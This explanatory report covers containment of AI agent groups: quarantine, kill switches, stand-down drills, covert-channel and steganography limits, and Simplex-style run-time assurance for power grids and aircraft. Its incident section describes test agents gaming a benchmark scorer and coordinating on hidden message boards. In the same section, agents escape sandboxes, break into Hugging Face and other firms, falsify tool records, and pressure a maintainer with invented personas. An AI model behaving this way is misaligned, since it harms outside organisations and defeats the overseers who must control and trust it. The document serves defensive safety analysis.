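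Xie and colleagues tested software that checks the messages agents send each other. It splits each message into separate claims, blocks those that contradict confirmed facts, and either marks the rest as unverified or investigates them. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents could communicate with each other.

The position of faulty agents also matters in much larger groups. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had all settled on one of two words, then added a minority that always used the other. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the minority needed to be about 3% of the population to change everyone's choice if it occupied the hubs, 16% if it was placed at random, and 35% if it occupied the least connected positions.

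Sparse networks took up to twelve times as long to agree on a word initially. But for most of the models, the agreed word was easier to overturn in a networked population than in one where any agent could talk to any other, so fewer links are not always safer. The experiment tested harmless conventions, whereas a malicious instruction may need only one agent to spread it. The simulated agents also copied the behaviour of older models such as GPT-4o. Still, both studies suggest that an operator should put its strictest checks on the best-connected agents, which on the grid are the schedulers.

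### Blast radius on the grid

If the grid operator starts by letting all twelve agents write to each other in free text, a malicious instruction that reaches one forecaster can spread to the other eleven agents, including the one that operates the switches.

The operator now divides the network into three zones of four: the forecasters, the maintenance agents, and the three schedulers with the switching agent. Agents can still write freely within their zone, but messages to another zone must pass through a gateway that accepts only fixed fields, such as the four numbers of a forecast. The same forecaster can reach only three others by free text, and the number of one-way free-text links falls from 132 to 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. If the gateway works, an outbreak of malicious text can infect at most four agents, whatever R is.

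The number of links alone is a poor measure of how far a failure can spread. If the twelve agents were arranged in a ring and each wrote only to its two neighbours, there would be only 24 links, but an instruction could still reach every agent. A file store that every agent could read would also reconnect the three zones.

The zones do not stop a compromised forecaster from sending the schedulers false numbers, so it can cause harm outside its own zone. The schedulers' zone is the most dangerous place for an infection to start, because it contains the switching agent. The operator should require fixed formats inside that zone as well. The gateway is also a hub, which is a good reason to build it as a simple program rather than a language model.

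### Quarantine and automatic halts

To quarantine an agent, the operator blocks its messages in both directions, withdraws its access and keeps a copy of its memory and files for investigation. Quarantining or repairing only the original attacker is usually not enough. In *INFA-Guard* (2026), a group of agents could still collapse after the original attackers had been found and repaired, because the agents they had infected kept spreading the malicious instruction. Infected agents are directly connected to malicious ones in the network, so the operator can use the message log to decide which agents to check first. If a forecasting agent has sent messages to three others since it was infected, the operator can quarantine those three as well until somebody has examined them.

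*Share-Borne AI Virus* points out that wiping an agent's memory does not end an outbreak, because the next infected file can infect the agent again. The operator has to withdraw the infected files too, and can also screen what agents save to memory. A standard classifier caught every infected memory from the paper's main attack, but it wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. A few widely read files did much of the damage, so checking those first would save effort.

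Quarantine can begin automatically through a circuit breaker, a rule that halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. For example, the gateway might cut off any agent that sends five invalid messages in a minute. FINOS recommends circuit breakers for failing agents and a way for the rest of the system to keep running with reduced capabilities. On the grid, three forecasters could keep working after the fourth is cut off.

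A sensitive threshold triggers a halt sooner but causes more false alarms. If each of the twelve agents has a 1% chance of a false halt on any day, the operator should expect one about every eight days. Engineers who get tired of these may raise the threshold or switch the rule off. But a later halt allows more work to be based on the error. Xie and colleagues found that a correction at the second step of a project came after one round of such work, while a correction at the sixth step came after almost four.

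### Stopping the whole group

Sometimes the operator can't tell which agents are affected and has to stop them all. There is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it, because powerful AI systems run across many computers. A group shutdown needs several actions, and their order matters:

1. Stop the software that launches agents, so that none of them can start a helper or a replacement.
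2. Revoke every credential, including those that agents have passed on to helpers.
3. Cancel queued and scheduled work. A switching request timed for 15:00 may go ahead even if the scheduler that made it stopped at 14:00.
4. End the running agents and their helpers.
5. Search for copies that are running elsewhere.
6. Keep the logs, memories and files that investigators will need.

Credentials are easier to revoke if each agent has its own. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* quotes Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket, who recommends a unique key for every agent. If agents share a key, the operator can't tell which one is misusing it, or cut that one off without cutting off the others.

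Copies are harder to deal with. An agent may have started another instance of itself on a forgotten server, or someone may have copied the model's files. Under the US government's October practices for training and evaluating AI, developers should watch any channel through which an agent could copy a model's files or run it unmonitored, The Vanguard USA reports. Searching a whole economy may be hopeless. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, a manager at the security company Check Point says that AI already runs on phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down.

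A single operator is in a better position to contain a failure if it has kept an inventory of its agents. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises dividing agents into small local groups, each of which the operator can control through its existing cloud platform. The article also mentions Sentry, which the chip company Nvidia launched in September 2026 to monitor and quarantine agents at the hardware level.

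The operator must also decide in advance who may order the agents to stop. Otherwise, the AI company that supplies the model and the head of IT at the firm using it might each expect the other to act. Under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can stop them all. If several organisations share the system, each can stop only its own agents.

A shutdown can also cause problems. Halting the switching agent halfway through a sequence could leave a line out of service, so engineers need a safe way to finish the job by hand. Milder measures may be enough. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down those models in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. A grid operator could take the same three steps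 in order, first limiting the schedulers to one request a minute, then pausing them, and shutting them down only if the trouble continues.

### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing shutdown procedures with a stand-down drill, which checks whether an agent that has been told to stop has lost its access and stopped acting. It argues that organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team, and give agents no access to the organisations' systems until the agents pass.

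Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a stop test for broadband companies. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including an unsent message to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then independently checks what stopped, because a green light on a dashboard is not sufficient evidence. A dashboard could miss the failure in Eurasia Review's hypothetical example, in which a military logistics system acknowledges an order to stop while a helper agent continues to redirect shipments through another service.

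On the grid, a drill for all twelve agents might measure the following:

| Measurement | Independent check |
|---|---|
| Time from the order to the last action that any system accepted | Logs kept by the switches and databases |
| Queued actions that ran after the order | Simulated requests timed for later that day |
| Credentials that still work | A tester tries each one |
| Helpers and copies still running | Records from the cloud platform |
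| Messages still passing between agents | The gateway's log |
| Ability to manage without the agents | Engineers run a simulated grid by hand for several hours |

The operator should set a target for the first measurement based on how fast the agents can do damage. If each of the three schedulers can send a request every two seconds and revocation takes 30 seconds, 45 requests could get through after the order. The operator could speed up revocation or lower the permitted request rate so that fewer get through.

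These are commentators' proposals and not yet an established standard. Agents that stop when told to in a drill also reveal little about agents that try to carry on. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. For a harder test, the operator can replace one agent with a simple program that ignores the order, keeps its old credentials and keeps sending requests. If none of the requests get through, the controls did not depend on the agent's cooperation. Even then, 20 successful drills in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and a real agent might try something that the program did not.

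## Has containment of AI agents held in practice?

In 2026, several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents they were testing had acted against real organisations without permission. Most of these incidents happened during tests of how well the agents could attack computer systems. Developers run such tests before releasing a model, and usually switch off some safeguards to see the most it can do. In many cases the agents had an open internet connection, by mistake or on purpose, so they were barely contained. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, however, OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment where it had isolated them.

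### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a known software flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access, but the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal package store. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026) describes how agents used this store to leave each other messages and then to get out of their sandboxes. Times in the table are in UTC.

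| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note in the store asking others for a missing file | No response reported |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test need not stop |
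| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents put the store out of action | Staff discovered the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new board | No response reported |
| 10–13 July | Agents found exposed login credentials and broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
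| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then the public |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

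The agents ran commands on 41 of the production programs that serve Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. They got from the first of these programs to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Drexler's argument that collusion gets harder as the participants become more varied therefore barely applies here.

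The agents were trying to cheat on the test. At least 198 of the tasks may be impossible, since no model has ever solved them, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on this check, which the agents were trying to fool. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions.

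### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI's alarms never identified the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came almost eight days after agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, and it concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems. Staff found the link to Hugging Face the next day, when credentials they had recovered matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Staff took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the tests, and agents read 956 stored secrets in that time.

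Some OpenAI staff had seen agents using an earlier board in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the earlier board existed or understand why it mattered. The June alert worked, but a person decided to let the test continue, so better detectors would not have fixed this.

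Three safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products were absent: classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the usual system prompts, and a second model that reviews risky tool calls. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that its production harness and system prompt made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and one agent is enough to post a working credential for the others. However, those seven might have done nothing without a busy board to join.

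OpenAI's training had also encouraged the behaviour. The company trained the research model partly during the weeks when the store still offered a message board and a route to the internet. It later reviewed one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as the run progressed.

The independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues supports much of this account, but they describe several limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company chose which dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. Their scope excluded the earlier training incidents and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About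 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents under investigation had falsified, apparently only as small trials.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further, for instance by establishing whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months.

### The other breaches of 2026

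Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six runs in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

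The three models involved behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that this might be the real internet, but reasoned its way back to believing in a simulation.
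- A newer research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The internet connection was certainly an operational failure, but Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to explain that way, because it continued after it no longer held its false belief about the internet. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

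Meta confirmed a similar case in August, also in an environment run by Irregular. Its model got into another company's systems and changed them. Google also traced an incident to a test environment that someone had left connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. It ran one cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models with any developer misuse filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on somebody being vigilant.

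One of AISI's agents also posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI had separated the agents from its own internal systems, and none tried to break into those. But the agents were still connected to each other through the public internet, much as OpenAI's agents had been through the package store.

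By late September, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, and it expected to notify more, Tom's Guide reports. That month an agent in training also reached an outside chatbot, which led to the pause and the new training rules described earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* covers tests that OpenAI described in October, in which agents in separate virtual machines on the same computer exchanged data without a network connection. OpenAI had asked the agents to try, and in most of the tests it pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol.

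| Case | Safeguard that was missing or failed | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May–July | Separate package stores and credentials for separate agents; a decision to stop after the first alerts | Shared infrastructure, late detection |
| Anthropic, from April | A check that the outside company's environment was offline; live monitoring | Wrong configuration, late detection |
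| Meta, confirmed in August | A check of the outside company's network settings | Wrong configuration |
| Google | A check of the test environment's connections | Wrong configuration |
| AISI, July | A list of permitted internet destinations; monitoring built for the test | Excess access, late detection |
| OpenAI training, September | A complete block on outside connections | Incomplete isolation |
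| OpenAI's own test, October | Separate hardware for agents that must not communicate | Shared infrastructure |

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Anthropic searched every run in which a model could have reached the internet and found that models got into a real organisation's systems in 6 of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts at one difficult challenge, or about one in 12, with the internet open every time. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two organisations counted different events under different conditions. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI found came from a single agent's sustained effort, so they are not independent events.

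The cases also do not represent ordinary use. The agents were told to break into something and often could not complete their task by the permitted route. A grid operator's forecasting agent has no such instructions, although it might also be given a task it cannot finish.

Developers choose what to disclose, and controls that work are seldom reported. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but outsiders know this only because the agent then found another way. Breaches can also go unreported. Most of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing, so there may well be others that nobody has found. A failure rate based on public reports would be too high because of the missing successes and too low because of the missing breaches, and nobody knows by how much.

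### Bad engineering or a limit of containment?

Many security specialists attribute these incidents to ordinary mistakes. In *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests*, Paganini (2026) blames excessive access and weakly isolated test infrastructure. But according to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security, which implies that better containment would have solved only part of the problem.

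The engineering explanation of the Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI cases is convincing as far as containment goes. Failures that occurred because restrictions weren't enforced are little evidence about how well restrictions hold when they are.

The July incident is harder to classify. OpenAI found the first serious flaw, closed it and brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents had reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product. Arguably, OpenAI should have removed the agents' access to the store altogether, as it did later in July. The incident was still an engineering failure, but fixing each flaw as it appeared probably would not have prevented it.

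Numbers make it worse. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

If the agents are separate, only the one that finds a way out escapes, but if they share a message board, all of them can learn the way out within minutes. Real agents built on one model would not search independently, so the figure is only illustrative. It still suggests that an operator should judge a sandbox by the number of agents testing it, and should treat communication between them as a containment failure even if nothing has left the sandbox.

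Some researchers make a stronger claim, that containment has limits which no engineering can remove. They rely mainly on three ideas from computer science.

### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns, and wants to be sure that it passes nothing back to its owner. Blocking the program's messages and files is not enough, because it may have to send the owner a bill, for example, and the amount can carry information. If there are 16 possible amounts, each bill can carry up to four bits. Lampson also pointed to covert channels, which can arise as side effects of the program's work.

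Lampson's note offers examples and rules but does not prove that leaks are inevitable. Under its rules, a confined program should keep nothing after it finishes and should call only other confined programs. The customer should control whatever goes into the remaining channels. Where that is impractical, he suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. Listing every channel remains the difficulty, as the October test shows. OpenAI's virtual machines each have their own operating-system kernel, as The Stack explains, but they shared a physical computer.

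Limiting the rate can achieve a lot. Suppose an operator can show that a covert channel carries no more than one bit every 100 seconds:

- A 731-megabyte file, the size of one that agents copied in July, would take about 18,500 years to leak.
- A 256-bit access key would take about seven hours.
- If the key expires after ten minutes, only six of its bits can get out in time.

A slow channel is therefore enough to protect large files, but it protects keys only if they are short-lived. It does not protect a secret that fits into one bit, such as whether a line will be out of service tomorrow.

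### What undecidability proves

The second idea comes from the theory of computation. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm people. Like Franco and Gershenson's proof, described earlier, theirs uses a program that does harm only if another program finishes.

This rules out a checker that always gives the right answer, but not one that rejects any program it cannot show to be harmless. Such a checker would reject some harmless programs, perhaps many, but it need not let a harmful one through. A restrictive protocol works the same way.

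The proof also assumes that the program can carry out the harmful action when it reaches that step. A forecasting system with no way to operate the switches cannot disconnect a line, whatever programs it runs. The argument is stronger for a system that talks freely to people, because what it says can lead people to cause harm, and nobody can list every harmful conversation for a checker to look up.

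### Coordination that a transcript cannot reveal

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' warning that some coordination may look exactly like innocent traffic also has a mathematical basis. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (1998), Christian Cachin compared two probability distributions: P, for innocent messages, and Q, for messages with hidden content. The hiding is perfect if

D(P‖Q) = 0,

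where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. At zero they are identical. A detector that flags 5% of innocent messages will then flag exactly 5% of the others, and more computing power will not help.

This result applies only if the agents share a secret that the observer lacks and match the pattern of innocent messages precisely. Innocent messages must also vary unpredictably, because that variation hides the content. Ordinary prose varies a great deal, while the four-number forecast described earlier holds at most 26 bits. If conventional software computed the forecast from meter readings with a fixed formula, anyone with the readings could repeat the calculation, and there would be no room for a hidden message.

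A monitor can watch a program and halt it when it breaks a rule. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that such a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation is visible in the record of a single run. It can enforce "never disconnect both lines", but not "reveal nothing about the maintenance plan", because whether a message reveals the plan depends on what the agent would have sent if the plan had been different. The monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, for instance by blocking every message from an agent that has read the plan.

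Agents sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, pricing programs learned to keep prices high while communicating only through the prices themselves, so a complete transcript would show just two sellers choosing prices.

These limits don't explain what happened in July, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents without overcoming any of them. Its staff had seen an earlier message board in May and June. On the new one, the agents wrote largely readable messages, and they often stated what they were doing in their recorded reasoning.

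### Bounding a restricted system

The usual reply to the theoretical arguments is that operators don't need to predict what an agent will do if they can limit what it is able to do. OpenAI takes this view of its own agents, saying that they remain "bounded by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can communicate with", as quoted by the software company GitLab (2026). The phrase "can obtain" matters because in July the agents' original permissions were a poor guide to what they could reach.

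Suppose again that power lines A and B feed one district and either can carry the whole load. A small program checks every request to switch a line and refuses any that would leave both out of service. If at least one line is in service at the start, and every request the program accepts keeps at least one in service, no sequence of requests can black out the district by switching off both lines, however many agents send them and even if the agents collude.

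The program needs to handle only four combinations and four requests (take A out, put A back, and the same for B), so an engineer can test all 16 cases. The package store at OpenAI was a large commercial product with too many functions for anyone to test this way. The guarantee still depends on the agents having no other route to the switches and no way to alter the program. It also covers only what the switches control, so the district would still lose power if a storm brought down line B while A was out for maintenance.

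## How do power grids, vehicles and aircraft contain an unreliable controller?

Blocking dangerous requests is enough to protect a switch, because a switch stays where it was left. Many physical systems keep changing even if every request is blocked. The load on a power line can rise because the evening is cold, and a diving aircraft keeps losing height. Engineers in these fields therefore pair a capable but unverified controller with a simpler, verified one that can take over. They let the unverified controller act only while the verified one could still bring the system back to safety.

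In May 2016, this method saved a student F-16 pilot who had passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, introduced on the jets in late 2014, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. The unreliable controller was a person, but the system would have done the same for a faulty autopilot.

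### Simplex and run-time assurance

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made the general case for it in a 2001 paper on "using simplicity to control complexity", as Sha (2001) put it. It has three parts:

- The high-performance controller normally runs the system. It can be a neural network or anything else that engineers cannot fully verify.
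- The backup controller performs less well, but it is simple enough to verify.
- The monitor decides which of the two is in charge. The rule it applies is the switching condition.

The Boeing 777 similarly runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, according to *Certified Control* (2021). The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

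The monitor has to switch before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, so it is still obeying the rule against hitting walls, but no brakes can save it. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rules now, from a smaller safe set C. If x(t) is the state of the system at time t and the backup is in control, then

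x(t₀) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for every later t.

This means a system that starts in the safe set C stays there. The monitor must hand over to the backup while the system is still in C.

The monitor does not depend on how the high-performance controller works, so verifying the monitor gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex. This matters in commercial aviation, where a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 114 years to log that many hours, so nobody can establish such a rate for a new controller by flying it.

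Engineers call the wider family of such methods run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM describes an architecture for it in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard covers functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards and presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving them safe at the design stage. The monitor and backup must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

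### A power line with 6 MW to spare

Suppose a line on the grid has a limit of 100 MW. Its meter reads 92 MW but may be wrong by 2 MW, so the true flow could be 94. The most that the monitor can allow the flow to rise before the next check is

limit − reading − possible error = 100 − 92 − 2 = 6 MW.

The monitor allows a scheduler's request that would add 5 MW and blocks one that would add 7 MW. The 6 MW has to cover every cause of a rise, so if ordinary demand could add 1 MW before the next check, the scheduler can add only 5 MW.

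The monitor can also work without examining individual requests. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable region by the most the system can change in one time step. If the flow can rise by at most 1.5 MW a second and the monitor checks every four seconds, it needs a margin of 1.5 × 4 = 6 MW and switches to the backup once the reading passes 92 MW. Checking every two seconds reduces the margin to 3 MW, so the schedulers can use the line up to a reading of 95 MW.

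These figures assume that the backup stops the rise as soon as it takes over. If the backup works by turning down a generator that takes two seconds to respond, the flow could rise another 3 MW in that time. With checks every four seconds, the monitor would then have to switch at 89 MW instead of 92.

The operator must also decide when the schedulers get control back. If the monitor returned it as soon as the reading dropped to 88.9, control could pass back and forth every few seconds. It is better to wait for a clearly lower reading, such as 80.

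Schedulers can use more of the line when engineers understand the backup better. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the same point about Simplex in general, where safe switching is limited by how well engineers have described the region from which the backup can recover. Underestimating that region wastes capacity, while overestimating it invalidates the safety guarantee.

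### Two schedulers, one line

Now suppose two schedulers each request a change that would add 5 MW, and a separate monitor checks each request. Each monitor calculates 92 + 2 + 5 = 99 MW and approves. Both monitors worked correctly, but together the changes could bring the flow to 104 MW.

A joint check has to add up all the requests that could take effect before the next reading, much like the pooled limit described earlier. A physical network complicates the sum, because moving power between two regions usually affects several lines by different amounts. Suppose 40% of the first scheduler's shift, a, and 30% of the second's, b, would flow over this line. The monitor then has to enforce

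0.4a + 0.3b ≤ 6.

If each scheduler shifts 10 MW, the line gains 4 + 3 = 7 MW, which is too much, although either shift alone would be fine. The monitor needs a similar rule for every line that the shifts affect, and it needs current data on how the network is connected.

The backups also have to work when they run at the same time. Suppose each scheduler's backup relieves the line by moving 5 MW to the same neighbouring line, which has room for 8 MW. Either backup would work alone, but together they would overload the neighbouring line by 2 MW. The operator could easily miss this if it tests only one failure at a time.

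The operator could divide the allowance between the schedulers instead of using one central monitor. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) does this with contracts. Each component guarantees something about its own behaviour, assuming the others meet their guarantees. For example, each scheduler's monitor could ensure that its scheduler adds at most 3 MW to the line. Together, the two contracts then limit the total to 6 MW, as the rule for the whole line requires.

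Contracts also make verification more manageable by avoiding a single check of the whole system, which might have to consider 10¹² combinations if twelve components each had ten possible states. But, as with the individual limits described earlier, any share that one scheduler leaves unused is wasted.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes a different requirement by replacing the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks while the system runs. In the paper's case studies, this prevented collisions within groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The danger there was easy to define because a program can calculate the distance between two aircraft.

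### Zones, conduits and aircraft partitions

A monitor protects the line only if the schedulers cannot bypass it to reach the switches. Industrial operators commonly organise this kind of separation around IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control system security. They divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs, connected by communication channels called conduits. They then assess the risks to each zone and set a target security level, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

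The earlier division of the twelve grid agents into three zones with a gateway follows the same pattern. Under IEC 62443, the operator would probably also put the switching agent in its own zone, with a higher target level than the schedulers' zone. Some conduits can be one-way links, but the one to the switching agent must be two-way because it carries both requests and confirmations.

Conduits do not remove the confused deputy problem. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that a compromised agent could get past isolation by delegating work to another agent.

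Old equipment is another difficulty. In October 2026, the NSA recommended zero trust for operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. It acknowledged that older devices may not support the same controls as office computers, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. If a twenty-year-old switch can't check who sent a command, the conduit in front of it has to make that check.

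Aircraft designers have to separate programs that share one computer. The avionics standard ARINC 653 gives each program, or group of programs, a partition with its own fixed area of memory and fixed time slots on the processor. For example, in a repeating 100-millisecond cycle, flight control might get 50 milliseconds, the displays 30 and maintenance software 20. If the maintenance software gets stuck in a loop, it loses the processor when its 20 milliseconds are up, and flight control starts on time. Partitions can exchange messages only through ports that engineers configured in advance.

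The grid operator could use fixed allocations to stop a runaway forecaster from taking computing power the others need. Language models suit this arrangement less well than flight software does, because the time a model needs varies with the length of its answer. The operator would have to reserve time for the longest answer or cut some answers short. Fixed time slots also do not necessarily prevent covert communication through a shared processor cache, like that between OpenAI's testing agents.

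### What governments recommend for AI in control systems

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology environments, partly because models can produce plausible but false information. Nine agencies from seven countries, including Australia's cyber security centre, published the guidance in December 2025 for operators of critical infrastructure.

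The guidance uses the Purdue model, which arranges industrial networks in levels from 0, for sensors and other field devices, to 5, for business networks. Predictive machine learning typically operates at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps using data exported from the control network. The grid's forecasting and maintenance agents could fit that pattern, but a language-model agent that operates switches does not.

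The agencies do not rule out AI control altogether. Their recommendations include the following:

- The control network should push data out to the AI system, preferably by one-way transfer, so the AI system has no standing access to the control network.
- Operators should limit active control by AI unless a person is involved in the decision.
- Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.
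- Operators should set thresholds for that change, for instance if the AI system's performance drops too low.
- Logs should identify the AI system separately from people and other machines.

This is close to Simplex, with conventional automation as the backup, but much less exact. The agencies don't explain how to calculate a threshold or show that the backup could still recover once the system crosses it. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

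Newer guidance deals specifically with agents. ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber security centre, and five partner agencies wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and denying agents write access to logs. They suggest requiring several agents to approve moderate-stakes actions, and a person as well for high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents adds less protection if they share a model and its blind spots.

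The agencies say that an agent in an uncertain situation should, by default, stop and refer the matter to a person. That works well for an agent drafting a letter, because the letter can wait. They also call for graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some of its functions when others fail. For a power grid, this matters more than the ability to stop.

### Why a kill switch is not always safe

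If the software driving a car fails at 100 km/h, cutting power to all its controls leaves the car moving with nothing steering it. Designers of automated vehicles therefore plan a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down in the lane or pulling over. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared from that speed needs about seven seconds and 96 metres to stop. A backup has to keep steering and braking during that time, and it has to choose a suitable place to stop, because a car stopped on a level crossing, for example, is still in danger. An aircraft's backup has to work for longer, because it must keep flying the aircraft until it lands.

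A power grid needs constant control because supply has to match demand at all times. If it doesn't, the frequency drifts from its normal 50 or 60 hertz and protective equipment starts to disconnect generators or customers. A stock exchange can suspend trading for a few minutes, but switching off every controller on a grid could cause the blackout the operator wanted to prevent.

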